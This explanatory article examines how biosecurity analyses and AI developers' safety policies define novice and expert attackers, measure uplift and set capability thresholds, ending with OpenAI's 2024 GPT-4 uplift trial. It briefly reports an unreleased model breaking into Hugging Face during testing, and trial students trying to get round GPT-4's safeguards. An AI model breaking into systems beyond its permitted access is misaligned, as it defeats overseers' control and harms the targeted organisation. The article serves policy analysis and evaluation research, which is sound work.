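# How risk analyses define novice, intermediate and expert attackers

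## What a skill tier is and how one is set

Analysts who study the risk of biological and other mass-casualty weapons usually sort possible attackers by skill. The practice is older than the current worry about artificial intelligence, but it matters more now because companies and governments ask whether an AI model could help someone build such a weapon, and the answer depends a good deal on who that person is. A skill tier is a group of possible attackers whom an analyst treats as having about the same ability before any of them gets help from AI. The tiers are usually called novice, intermediate and expert, but these words have no fixed definitions. Novices are the lowest tier that a given analysis studies, experts are the highest, and intermediates are anyone in between, such as a science graduate or a biologist from another specialty.

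A molecular biologist with a doctorate may have spent ten years cutting and joining DNA without ever growing a virus. Her university would probably call her an expert, but a virologist would want to train her before leaving her alone with a culture. An analyst has to assign her to a tier, and the literature contains respectable grounds for choosing any of them.

### Why the starting point matters

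Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than the same kind of person can do with other available tools, such as a search engine. Measuring it requires a baseline, which the choice of skill tier sets. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviews how AI developers describe the attackers they worry about and warns that two laboratories can seem to measure the same risk while each is "measuring a delta against a different zero".

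Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that nine people with no training in biology each have a 2% chance of finishing a laboratory task with the internet alone and a 10% chance with a model, a fivefold increase. The molecular biologist goes from 40% to 45%. If a loose definition of "novice" admits her as the tenth member, the group's average goes from 5.8% to 13.5%, and the increase drops from fivefold to about 2.3-fold, although the model and the people are the same. The percentage-point gains hardly differ (8.0 against 7.7), so a reader needs to know both who was in the group and which measure the analyst chose.

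A tier's ceiling of eligibility is the most training a person may have and still count as a member, and its floor is the least. A study of novices with a ceiling but no floor can mix people who have never held a pipette with students halfway through a biology degree. An expert tier that requires only a doctorate includes both molecular biologists and people who have worked with dangerous viruses for decades.

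### Five yardsticks

The easiest way to set skill tiers is by academic degree, because anyone can check a degree and nobody has to take a test. Several AI companies use degrees in their safety policies. A degree is evidence that a person has studied the theory of a subject and, at doctoral level, has completed a piece of research in it, but it is poor evidence of which techniques she can carry out. By degree alone, the molecular biologist counts as an expert, regardless of her practical skills.

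Time spent in a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical material, is a closer measure of skill. It stands in for tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from colleagues and which written instructions do not fully convey. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives the example of experienced scientists who can see that their cells are happy but cannot explain to anyone else what a happy cell looks like. The value of lab time as a measure depends on the kind of work done. The molecular biologist has ten years of lab experience, but none with a living virus. Skill also fades without practice, so a count of years should include when the work was done.

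Prior work with the specific class of agent is a much stricter yardstick. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the same interview that expertise is specific to the organism, so a group that fails with one agent and switches to another starts almost from scratch. Her main evidence comes from interviews with former weapons scientists. In the 1970s, a new Soviet institute recruited accomplished civilian virologists, who needed about five years to learn the weapons-specific work even though people from an established weapons facility trained them. Former American weapons scientists told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. George Mason University (2024), summarizing the interview, writes that even a thorough knowledge of how civilian scientists work with these organisms "does not easily translate into expertise in creating and using bioweapons".

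This evidence is serious, but it consists largely of recollections by people who worked for states that wanted reliable military weapons. A small group content with something cruder might need less skill. So few people meet the standard that a researcher would also struggle to recruit an expert group. By this standard, the molecular biologist ranks at or near the bottom of the scale.

An analyst can also assign a tier by performance on a task instead of by background. This identifies people with doctorates whose skills have declined and skilled amateurs with no formal training, but only for the chosen task. A written test covers only the knowledge its writers put into questions, while a laboratory test takes far longer and covers only a few techniques. Testing also still requires a definition of expertise. To call a score expert, the analyst needs an expert baseline, which is the score of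 a chosen group of specialists, and must choose those specialists by some other criterion, often their degrees.

The last measure is resources or team size, which RAND used in a study of how to protect AI models from theft. Zhang describes its five tiers as running from amateurs to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The second tier is a single person with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000, personal equipment and proficiency in information security, so skill is only one of several criteria. The scheme was written for computer intruders and may not suit biology, where more money does not reliably bring more skill. By Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons and failed at every stage.

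Headcount is no more reliable a guide to capability than budget. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a journal article that preceded her book of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley attributes much of the success or failure of weapons programmes to how they organised and managed the work. She finds that these factors held back small programmes, including Aum Shinrikyo's, as well as large ones, and that secrecy added to the problem by keeping colleagues from sharing knowledge. Still, headcount captures something that the other measures miss. A molecular biologist working with a virologist, an engineer and a patron poses a different threat than she would alone, even though her degree and years of lab experience are the same.

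### Whether a degree can stand in for skill

In her 2014 book, Ouagrham-Gormley makes the best-known attempt to define tiers for this field by both theoretical and practical knowledge. In her scheme, a novice has a general education in the discipline but no specific or practical expertise. A sub-expert has advanced theoretical knowledge and a specialty, such as virology, but no practical experience of weapons work. An expert has advanced theoretical knowledge and practical expertise that applies directly to weapons work. She classes Aum Shinrikyo's staff as novices and most of the Iraqi and South African scientists as sub-experts, and she finds experts in the American and Soviet programmes.

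In this scheme, a novice has already studied the subject, so a member of the public who knows no biology is not on the scale. The sub-expert tier extends high enough to include a civilian virologist with a distinguished thirty-year career. A doctorate can therefore help distinguish a novice from a sub-expert, but not a sub-expert from an expert. The molecular biologist formally counts as a sub-expert, but even that may overstate her skill. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that specialists working outside their field may have to learn the work the same way novices do.

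A second source of skill tiers is the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition, which was not designed with weapons in mind. It describes five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Roughly, beginners work from explicit rules, and experts see what a situation calls for without going through the rules. Each stage describes a person's ability in a particular skill, so the same person can be an expert at joining DNA and a novice at growing cells. On this view, a degree is a fair proxy for skill only if the course included long practice of that skill. Zhang draws on both the Dreyfus stages and Ouagrham-Gormley's types for a five-level scale of prior knowledge.

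The third root is the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into kinds. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied it to biological weapons, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down in principle, but people have not done so because they are unable or unwilling to, or because it is impractical. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that can't be taught in words, so each learner has to acquire it by trial and error or by working beside a master. Collective tacit knowledge arises when experts from different disciplines work together, and it exceeds the sum of what they know separately.

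A doctorate is better evidence of some kinds of tacit knowledge than of others. A doctoral student picks up a good deal of weak tacit knowledge by working near colleagues, and she acquires somatic skill in the techniques of her own project. But no individual's degree can be evidence of collective knowledge, so a tier made up of lone individuals with doctorates necessarily leaves it out.

Ouagrham-Gormley returns to the point in a recent article on AI, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, with a Soviet case. One institute designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce it. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and then needed three more years to adapt the process to local conditions. The staff were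 professionals with full documentation, so the case suggests that an analyst can't judge what a team can do from its credentials alone. But it is only one case, from a large and rigid state programme, and it concerns production on a scale that few terrorists would attempt.

### Rating the task instead of the person

Before the AI debate, some assessments came at the question from the other end. They asked how much expertise an activity demands and left open who might have it. Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011), in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, are a clear example. Working from a project of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, they reviewed 27 earlier assessments, published between 1997 and 2008, of how terrorists might exploit legitimate research. State programmes were outside their scope. From these they drew up a list of 20 research activities, and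 an expert workshop gave each activity two scores from 1 to 3, where 3 means that the barrier is low. One score is for the expertise required and the other for the equipment. The threat level is their product:

threat level = expertise score × equipment score

The possible values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. One activity, which needed little skill and no special equipment, scored 9. Three scored 4, one scored 3 and two scored 2. The remaining 13 scored 1, most of them the sophisticated kinds of genetic alteration that had dominated public discussion. Suk and colleagues concluded that analysts had given "low tech" threats too little attention and had rarely asked how likely a terrorist was to succeed at the harder work. They blamed this partly on a neglect of tacit knowledge, and noted that repeating one well-known virus synthesis was difficult and slow even for virologists familiar with the system.

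The formula is crude. It measures how easy an attack is but not how many people it would harm. Multiplying the scores also hides whether expertise or equipment is the main barrier. Of the two activities that scored 2, one demands high expertise and middling equipment, and the other demands middling expertise and costly equipment. A skilled scientist without a laboratory would find the first much easier, and a wealthy group without a scientist would find the second easier, yet the table ranks the two activities equal. The scale also runs from low to high without describing a person at any point on it, so readers must decide for themselves whether the molecular biologist meets the "medium" bar.

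Crystal Boddie and colleagues surveyed 59 experts about the threat of biological weapons and the misuse of research. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers repeated rounds of questions. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that the experts' opinions on the risks were quite diverse.

### The dispute over de-skilling

Any rating of the skill a task requires can become outdated as tools improve. De-skilling is the claim that new tools take over work that once needed a trained person, so that people with less training can manage what is left. The argument developed around synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, partly by building them from standard parts. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, quoted by Jefferson and colleagues, wrote that the field's agenda included "a sustained, well-funded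 assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Markus Schmidt, who led a European project on the risks of synthetic biology, welcomed the prospect because he thought de-skilling might set off a wave of innovation as more people gained the skills to take part.

The idea also appears in an official background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. The paper, cited by Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, said that kits and other resources were making laboratory work easier for less skilled people and that the web was helping tacit knowledge to spread. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos also searched the influential policy reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity for the term "tacit knowledge" and did not find it in any of those they list.

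Sabra, Krin and colleagues make a more recent case for the same side in *Anthrax revisited* (2023). After reviewing more than 600 publications, they concluded that cheaper and easier tools for making and editing DNA keep increasing the number and variety of people who could misuse them. But they also write that past failures by terrorists show how intricate the work is, and that nobody can quantify how much scientific progress raises the chance of success.

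Jefferson and colleagues counter this with observations of people trying to do the work. The best come from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer living cells from standard parts. It is about as close to the de-skilled ideal as one could find. The teams usually had a lot of guidance from senior academics, and the students with biological training still did most of the daily laboratory work. One student planned to split his time between modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because the project was too short for him to learn the basics. An ethnographer who followed two other teams in 2009 recorded repeated experimental failures and standard parts that did not work reliably. Practising synthetic biologists told Jefferson and colleagues that engineers build aeroplanes from well-understood parts, yet members of the public still cannot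 build and fly one.

These observations are strong evidence against the claim that anybody can now engineer biology. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a science graduate can now do what used to need a doctorate, which is the claim that would move a boundary between tiers. The student who gave up had a deadline and teammates who could do the work for him. A patient attacker might have neither, though he would also lack the professors. The fieldwork is also old. In a scholarly discussion of Ouagrham-Gormley's book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), Lynn Eden asked whether the book's argument would still hold for newer methods of gene editing. She left the question open and proposed finding out which knowledge the new methods still require.

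The dispute matters for defining tiers because a tier based on training can keep the same members while they become able to do more. If a better kit caused the gain, the gain belongs in the baseline, since uplift counts only what an AI model adds to the other tools available. An old baseline would wrongly attribute the kit's effect to the model.

Language models have revived nearly the same argument. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, reports the worry that they "could upskill a wider range of actors". Ouagrham-Gormley replies in her article on de-skilling that a model's step-by-step answer is still explicit information, and that a user without skill in the domain cannot tell when it is wrong. She thinks that people who argue otherwise have, without saying so, reduced tacit knowledge to its weak form, the laboratory tips that someone could have written down. She argues that experts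 can interpret the output better, although they too would have to check it at the bench. If she is right, people need some prior skill to get much out of a model, and the least skilled may not gain the most. A trial can test this only if it gives the same model to people from more than one tier.

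## How company policies and laws describe the attacker

Most large AI developers publish a policy on what they will do if their models become dangerous. These policies contain capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. For biological and chemical weapons, companies usually define the threshold as the ability to help a particular kind of person, so a few words about that person's education can determine whether a company has to restrict a model.

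Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published policies as of 21 April 2026. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe attackers for either mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek and Minimax had largely not made this kind of disclosure, even though they release models that anyone can download and alter, which leaves them the least able to limit misuse after release.

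### The exact words

The table gives the wording of eight developers that describe an attacker. The phrases for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" comes from a list of thresholds, accurate as of May 2025, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That list includes thresholds from the Forum's members Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The remaining phrases come from Zhang. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

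| Developer | Date of policy | Less skilled attacker | More skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "well-resourced team" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "an expert" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "low-skilled actor"; "medium-skilled actor's (e.g., STEM education)" | "expert (PhD level education in related fields)" |
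| Meta | April 2026 | "low and moderate skill actors" | "high-skilled actors" |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | none |
| Amazon | February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | none |
| G42 | February 2025 | "individual with only introductory biology experience" | none |
| Magic | July 2024 | "non-expert malicious actor" | "an expert" |

Anthropic and OpenAI both set a minimum level of knowledge for their less skilled attacker, who has already studied something technical. A person who gave up science at school is therefore below the tier. Neither company states a maximum, though the word "basic" implies one. Amazon's phrase sets a maximum but no minimum, and the maximum is unclear because even a physicist with a doctorate is not a subject-matter expert in microbiology. G42 comes closest to setting both limits, since its attacker has some introductory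 biology and the word "only" excludes anyone with more. Magic mentions both experts and non-experts, so its description excludes nobody.

Magic and Amazon describe computer attackers in more detail than biological attackers. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon defines "moderately skilled" as having an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations.

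Zhang argues that a company can't test its models realistically against an attacker it has not described. Several policies include a promise of realistic testing. Microsoft, for instance, wants its testing to reflect the resources attackers would have. Suppose a tester gives a model several tries at a problem and counts a success if any try works. If each try has an independent 5% chance of working, the model succeeds about 23% of the time with five tries and about 99% with a hundred. Zhang asks how many tries fit the attacker's time and money, and a label such as "low-skilled" isn't enough to tell. Skill also matters, because a hundred tries are of little use to someone who can't tell which one worked.

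Still, a company can define its attacker outside its policy. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They barred anyone who had completed a biology degree from the biology part of their trial. A survey that covers only policies can therefore make a company's definition look vaguer than the one it uses in testing. But the public commitment is in the policy, and Amazon could set a different limit on participants' training in its next trial without changing that policy.

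### A science graduate under two policies

Company policies can classify the same person differently. Anthropic would put someone who has a bachelor's degree in biology but has not worked in a laboratory since graduating in its lower tier, because the company gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that tier. OpenAI would probably call this person a novice, while Microsoft would call them medium-skilled, one step above its lowest level.

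Microsoft's placing has consequences, because the company assigns a risk level to each combination of person and weapon. The Frontier Model Forum reproduces the levels, which amount to this grid:

| Risk level | Low-skilled person | Medium-skilled person | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | – | – | some help with a known threat |
| High | – | meaningful uplift for a known threat | meaningful uplift for a novel threat |
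| Critical | much lower barriers to a known threat | – | meaningful uplift for a highly dangerous novel threat |

Microsoft's risk level for a known threat rises as the person's skill falls. This is reasonable because far more people lack a science degree than hold a doctorate. Microsoft therefore rates help to our graduate as High, and could rate the same help to her neighbour, who never studied science, as Critical.

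Whether a company can truthfully announce "no uplift to novices" depends on whom it counts as a novice. In a hypothetical trial of 100 people, half are science graduates and half gave up science at school. Without a model, 10% of the graduates and 2% of the others finish a task. With the model, 30% of the graduates finish it and the others stay at 2%. An analyst who uses Microsoft's low-skilled tier counts only the people who gave up science, and can truthfully report no uplift. An analyst who uses Anthropic's lower tier counts only the graduates, and has to report that the success rate tripled. If a third analyst counts everyone in the trial as a novice, the rate rises from 6% to 16%, about 2.7 times the original rate.

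If the announcement uses Anthropic's definition, we can conclude that our graduate got no help. We can't conclude that if it uses Microsoft's bottom tier, which doesn't cover her, though Microsoft's policy would still cover such help at the High level. A news report or another company's safety case might repeat the announcement without its definition, and people might then assume it applies to her.

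The definitions also differ on what the attacker must have studied. A computer science graduate fits Anthropic's example as well as a biologist does, but OpenAI asks for a *relevant* background, which may exclude the computer scientist. Microsoft writes "STEM education" without saying how much, so a second-year student might already be medium-skilled. Microsoft's expert needs doctoral-level education, but "related fields" are enough, so a molecular biologist who has never grown a virus would qualify.

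Meta's wording partly avoids the problem by grouping low and moderate skill together, so the graduate belongs in the group whether an analyst rates her as low or moderate. But the wording doesn't specify where moderate skill ends, so a broad reading of "moderate" would include the molecular biologist too.

### Resources in place of skill

Google DeepMind describes its attacker by resources. In the Forum's list from May 2025, the company's threshold was significant assistance to "a low-resourced actor". By September 2025, the phrase in the version Zhang surveyed was "low to medium resourced actors". This added better-funded people but still specified no level of skill.

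The term "low-resourced actor" covers people with very different skills. A retired virologist with $5,000 and a spare room qualifies, and so does a teenager with the same money. A model that saves the virologist some reading might make a real difference to what she can do, while the teenager might not get past the first practical step. Or the virologist might need no help and the teenager might gain a little. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a statement about "low-resourced actors", because it doesn't specify how many of each kind of person the testers had in mind.

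The tier also leaves out people whom most analysts would want it to include. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, might sit above a low-to-medium tier because of its $10 million, even though its skill puts it at the bottom.

Describing attackers by their resources makes more sense as part of a plan to prevent model theft. In a passage that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind reasons that the low-to-medium-resourced people who would gain most from help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal its models at the level of the third tier in RAND's study of model security, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Using one description for both weapon-making and theft keeps the policy consistent. Budget and headcount are fair measures of someone's ability to steal a model, but weaker measures of what they can do in a laboratory.

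Trained people could be counted as a resource, in which case a low-resourced group is by definition short of them. If Google DeepMind means this, the tier does limit skill, but by an unknown amount. This reading would also be hard to apply to the virologist, who has the skill herself and doesn't need to hire anybody.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons had the fullest description of an attacker in the Forum's list, covering both skill and resources. It applied to people with basic STEM backgrounds who had funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the start. The baseline was what they could do with the online resources available in 2023. The July 2026 threshold keeps the technical background but omits the funding, the year and the 2023 baseline. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used the phrase about undergraduate degrees for all four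 kinds of CBRN weapon, but the current threshold uses it only for chemical and biological weapons.

### Experts as attackers and expert-level help

In these documents, "expert" can describe either the attacker or the quality of the model's help. People often confuse the two uses, which require different evidence.

OpenAI uses the word "expert" for the attacker in its highest biological threshold, called Critical. A model crosses this threshold if it can enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once somebody connects it to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. This is a much heavier consequence than at the lower threshold, called High, where a model needs adequate safeguards before release.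 Yet OpenAI defines "novice" only loosely and doesn't define "expert" at all. A model might help a virologist with thirty years of experience create something new but fall far short of what a molecular biologist would need, so whether OpenAI has to stop work could depend on which of them counts as an expert.

OpenAI announced changes to the framework after two events in the summer of 2026. One of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) described the plan as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI used the word "evolve" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The changes OpenAI set out concern monitoring, alignment and the security of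 its research systems, and do not include a new definition of a novice or an expert in biology.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, so that version's definition of a novice appears to stand. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, still applied the framework to the model and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November, none of which is a new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, deals with containment, monitoring and safeguards against misuse.

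Anthropic has changed its wording for more capable attackers more than once. In May 2025, its higher threshold concerned "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. By April 2026, in the version that Zhang read, the example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", which no longer had to belong to a state. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to creating new weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

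Anthropic explains these terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. The "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. "Otherwise" means with only the best AI models of 2023. This answers some of the questions Zhang asked the industry, such as what counts as well-resourced.

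Microsoft would class the team's young scientists as experts because they have doctorates. Anthropic's revised threshold treats them as part of the attacking team, and the model would supply the much rarer expertise they lack. The threshold therefore describes both an attacker and a standard of help, and perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the highest level of skill it describes.

Amazon's threshold, as the Forum quotes it, is "expert-level, interactive instruction" that would enable a non-expert to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Here "expert-level" describes the instruction, while the attacker is a non-expert. Gupta and colleagues give a concrete standard for such instruction, asking whether the model's is as accurate, clear and deep as that of someone with a relevant doctorate and experience teaching technical subjects to non-experts.

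Graders can check whether a model's answers are as good as an expert's without recruiting novices, but finding out whether novices can use those answers requires comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't. In Amazon's trial, model-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-equivalent ratings for instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. This shows that expert-level help does not always produce uplift, although the result covers only planning, because the participants wrote plans and built nothing.

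The same distinction explains the order of the three CBRN capability tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. A Tier 1 model may give minor uplift to experts, a Tier 2 model gives meaningful help to novices (defined as in the Preparedness Framework), and a Tier 3 model enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. The person helped changes from expert to novice and back because the tiers follow the danger of the outcome, not the attacker's skill. OpenAI illustrates Tier 2 with information "similar to direct interactions with subject matter experts", so "expert" there describes the quality of the help, while the attacker is a novice.

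Readers need to know how much a model "helps experts" and what it helps them do. OpenAI places minor help to an expert at the bottom of its scale and enough help to create a new threat at the top.

### What governments have written

Official texts also switch between describing people and describing the help AI gives them. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI defined a class of powerful models partly by their potential for "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons. The order did not define "non-expert". It was an early official version of an idea that companies later wrote into their thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

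California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, instead describes the assistance a model gives, regardless of who receives it. Under the law, "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon is one of the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Excellent advice counts as expert-level whether the model gives it to a virologist or a teenager. The law still requires that the model contribute materially to the harm.

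A regulator who looks at the quality of a model's answers does not have to decide whether a biology graduate is a novice. But the law then needs a standard for "expert-level" answers, which still requires deciding who counts as an expert. Advice that would impress a molecular biologist may seem naive to a specialist in the relevant virus.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has drafted guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. Gupta and colleagues summarise it as saying that evaluations should mimic the context in which people are expected to use a model. A developer who follows this advice has to choose which skill tier of user to mimic. Gupta and colleagues made that choice by giving their participants standard attacker profiles and limits on resources.

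OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes the risk even more broadly. It refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or increasing the impact they could achieve. Lower barriers mostly concern people who could not do the work before, while greater impact also concerns people who already could. Both matter, but a measure of one is a poor guide to the other. The term "malicious actors" also describes a motive without specifying a level of skill.

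According to Zhang, governments have so far mostly required companies to be open about their practices and left the technical choices to them. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks. This makes their definitions easier to inspect, but companies can still define attackers differently.

### Have the companies converged?

The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus around what it calls a "non-expert uplift" threshold. It describes the published biological thresholds as "slight variations" on the question of whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum claims full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled attackers, and it acknowledges that companies vary in how they treat more skilled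 ones.

Every company in the Forum's list is concerned about helping people who lack expertise or resources. Gupta and colleagues also compared the major frameworks and found that the frameworks largely require the users in an uplift study to be non-experts, but that companies differ substantially in how they put their thresholds into practice.

The table supports the claim only at that level of generality. The biology graduate is in Anthropic's lower tier and Microsoft's middle one. Amazon's policy might count her as a non-expert, but she would not have qualified for Amazon's trial. Google DeepMind's phrase does not mention her training. Microsoft puts the common threshold at High if "low-skilled" means people like her, and at Critical if it means people with less training. The Forum's summary would be accurate in both cases.

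The companies also compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 in the threshold that the Forum quotes, and Amazon uses other publicly available research or tools. Suppose a science graduate has a 5% chance of finishing a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with those of 2023 and 10% with today's, and a new model raises her chance to 20%. Her uplift is fourfold by OpenAI's baseline, 2.5-fold by Anthropic's old one and twofold by Amazon's. The Forum defends a fixed year by arguing that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what people can do overall, but it also warns that a fixed year may become too rigid, and it leaves the choice open.

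The task also varies between companies. OpenAI's High threshold requires only that the novice can create a known threat. Anthropic requires that people can create or obtain a weapon and deploy it, and Amazon requires that they can reliably produce and deploy one. A model that enabled a graduate to make a weapon but not to deploy it might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. All the companies also describe the required help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that these words leave room for judgement.

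The Forum's evidence is also limited. Its list covers six of its own members, and an industry body has some interest in finding that its members agree. Zhang's survey of twelve developers is a harder test of agreement, because some of them don't describe an attacker. The Forum's list dates from May 2025, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have changed their wording since.

How much this matters depends on how the threshold is used. The Forum recommends using it mainly to decide when a model needs a closer look or better safeguards, and notes that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory. Rough agreement about which attackers to consider may be enough for that purpose, but it isn't enough for comparing two companies that both report that a threshold has not been crossed, because one may have considered a biology graduate and the other someone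 without that training.

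## Trials that tested more than one skill group

Trials run by different companies usually differ in model, task and scoring as well as in participants, so nobody can tell how much of the difference in results is due to the participants' skill. A better test gives people from different skill tiers the same tasks and the same graders. Few organisations have tried this. OpenAI came closest in January 2024, the research organisation RAND varied the backgrounds of whole teams, and Meta tested participants in pairs. Anthropic has tested people with and without biology training, but in separate trials.

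### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. Experts needed a doctorate and professional wet-lab experience, while students needed at least one university-level course in biology.

The student tier had a minimum requirement but no stated upper limit, which let in students who were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. Their median age was 25. OpenAI therefore declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general, or to compare its students with its experts.

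Every participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating and using a biological threat. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent and process so that no one would learn a complete route to a weapon. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half had GPT-4 as well. A grader with a doctorate in virology marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Answers that left out an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it.

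| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | doctorate and professional wet-lab experience | at least one university-level biology course |
| Model | research-only GPT-4, which answered dangerous questions | standard GPT-4, with its usual safeguards |
| Average gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness (10-point scale) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Conversations with a refusal | about 1% | about 10% |

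The experts' gain in accuracy was about three and a half times the students', but the two groups used different models, so the trial can't show how much of the gap came from skill. The result is therefore weaker support than it appears for Ouagrham-Gormley's view that people need prior skill to get much out of a model.

OpenAI wanted to see everything GPT-4 could provide, so it removed the model's refusals. It considered this research-only version too sensitive for general use and gave it only to the vetted experts, who worked under observation at a secure site, without their phones. This version also made up for the experts' inexperience with AI, because they did not have to learn how to get past the safeguards. About half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did.

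The students spent a fair amount of time trying to get round those safeguards. The groups' gains in accuracy differed by 0.63 points. If the research-only version would have raised any user's accuracy by that much more than the standard one, the experts' training added nothing to their gain. Refusals probably can't explain the whole gap, because they appeared in only about a tenth of the students' conversations. However, the research-only model also gave longer answers and more figures, and it cited sources more often, some of which it had invented.

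OpenAI also could not tell whether the people with GPT-4 gave more complete answers because they knew more or because they wrote more down. Models write at length, whereas people searching the internet don't always record every detail they find.

### What 25 people in a group can show

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Making many comparisons raises the chance that some values will fall below 0.05 by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Two groups, five measures and five tasks make 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI says the difference in accuracy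 would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and skipped the correction, but it doesn't make clear whether this applies to both groups.

A standard formula gives the smallest gain that a trial of this size can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain = (a + b) × s × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each arm of the trial, and s is the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how much the scores vary. The constant a depends on how strict the test is (1.64 for a one-sided test at 0.05, and 3.09 at 0.001), and b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 25 people in each arm, the smallest detectable gain is about 0.7 standard deviations at 0.05 and 1.1 at 0.001, both of which are large effects.

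Showing that one tier gained more than another is harder still. The comparison uses four averages instead of two, so √(2/n) becomes √(4/n), and the smallest detectable difference at 0.05 rises to about one standard deviation. A trial needs twice as many people in every arm to measure this difference as precisely as a single tier's gain. OpenAI tested each group's gain separately but did not test the difference between the gains.

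OpenAI warns against relying too heavily on statistical significance here, because the usual tests guard against false alarms, while a safety team may worry more about missing a real danger. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it considered a concerning level. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. The overall effect among the experts was moderately large, though again not statistically significant.

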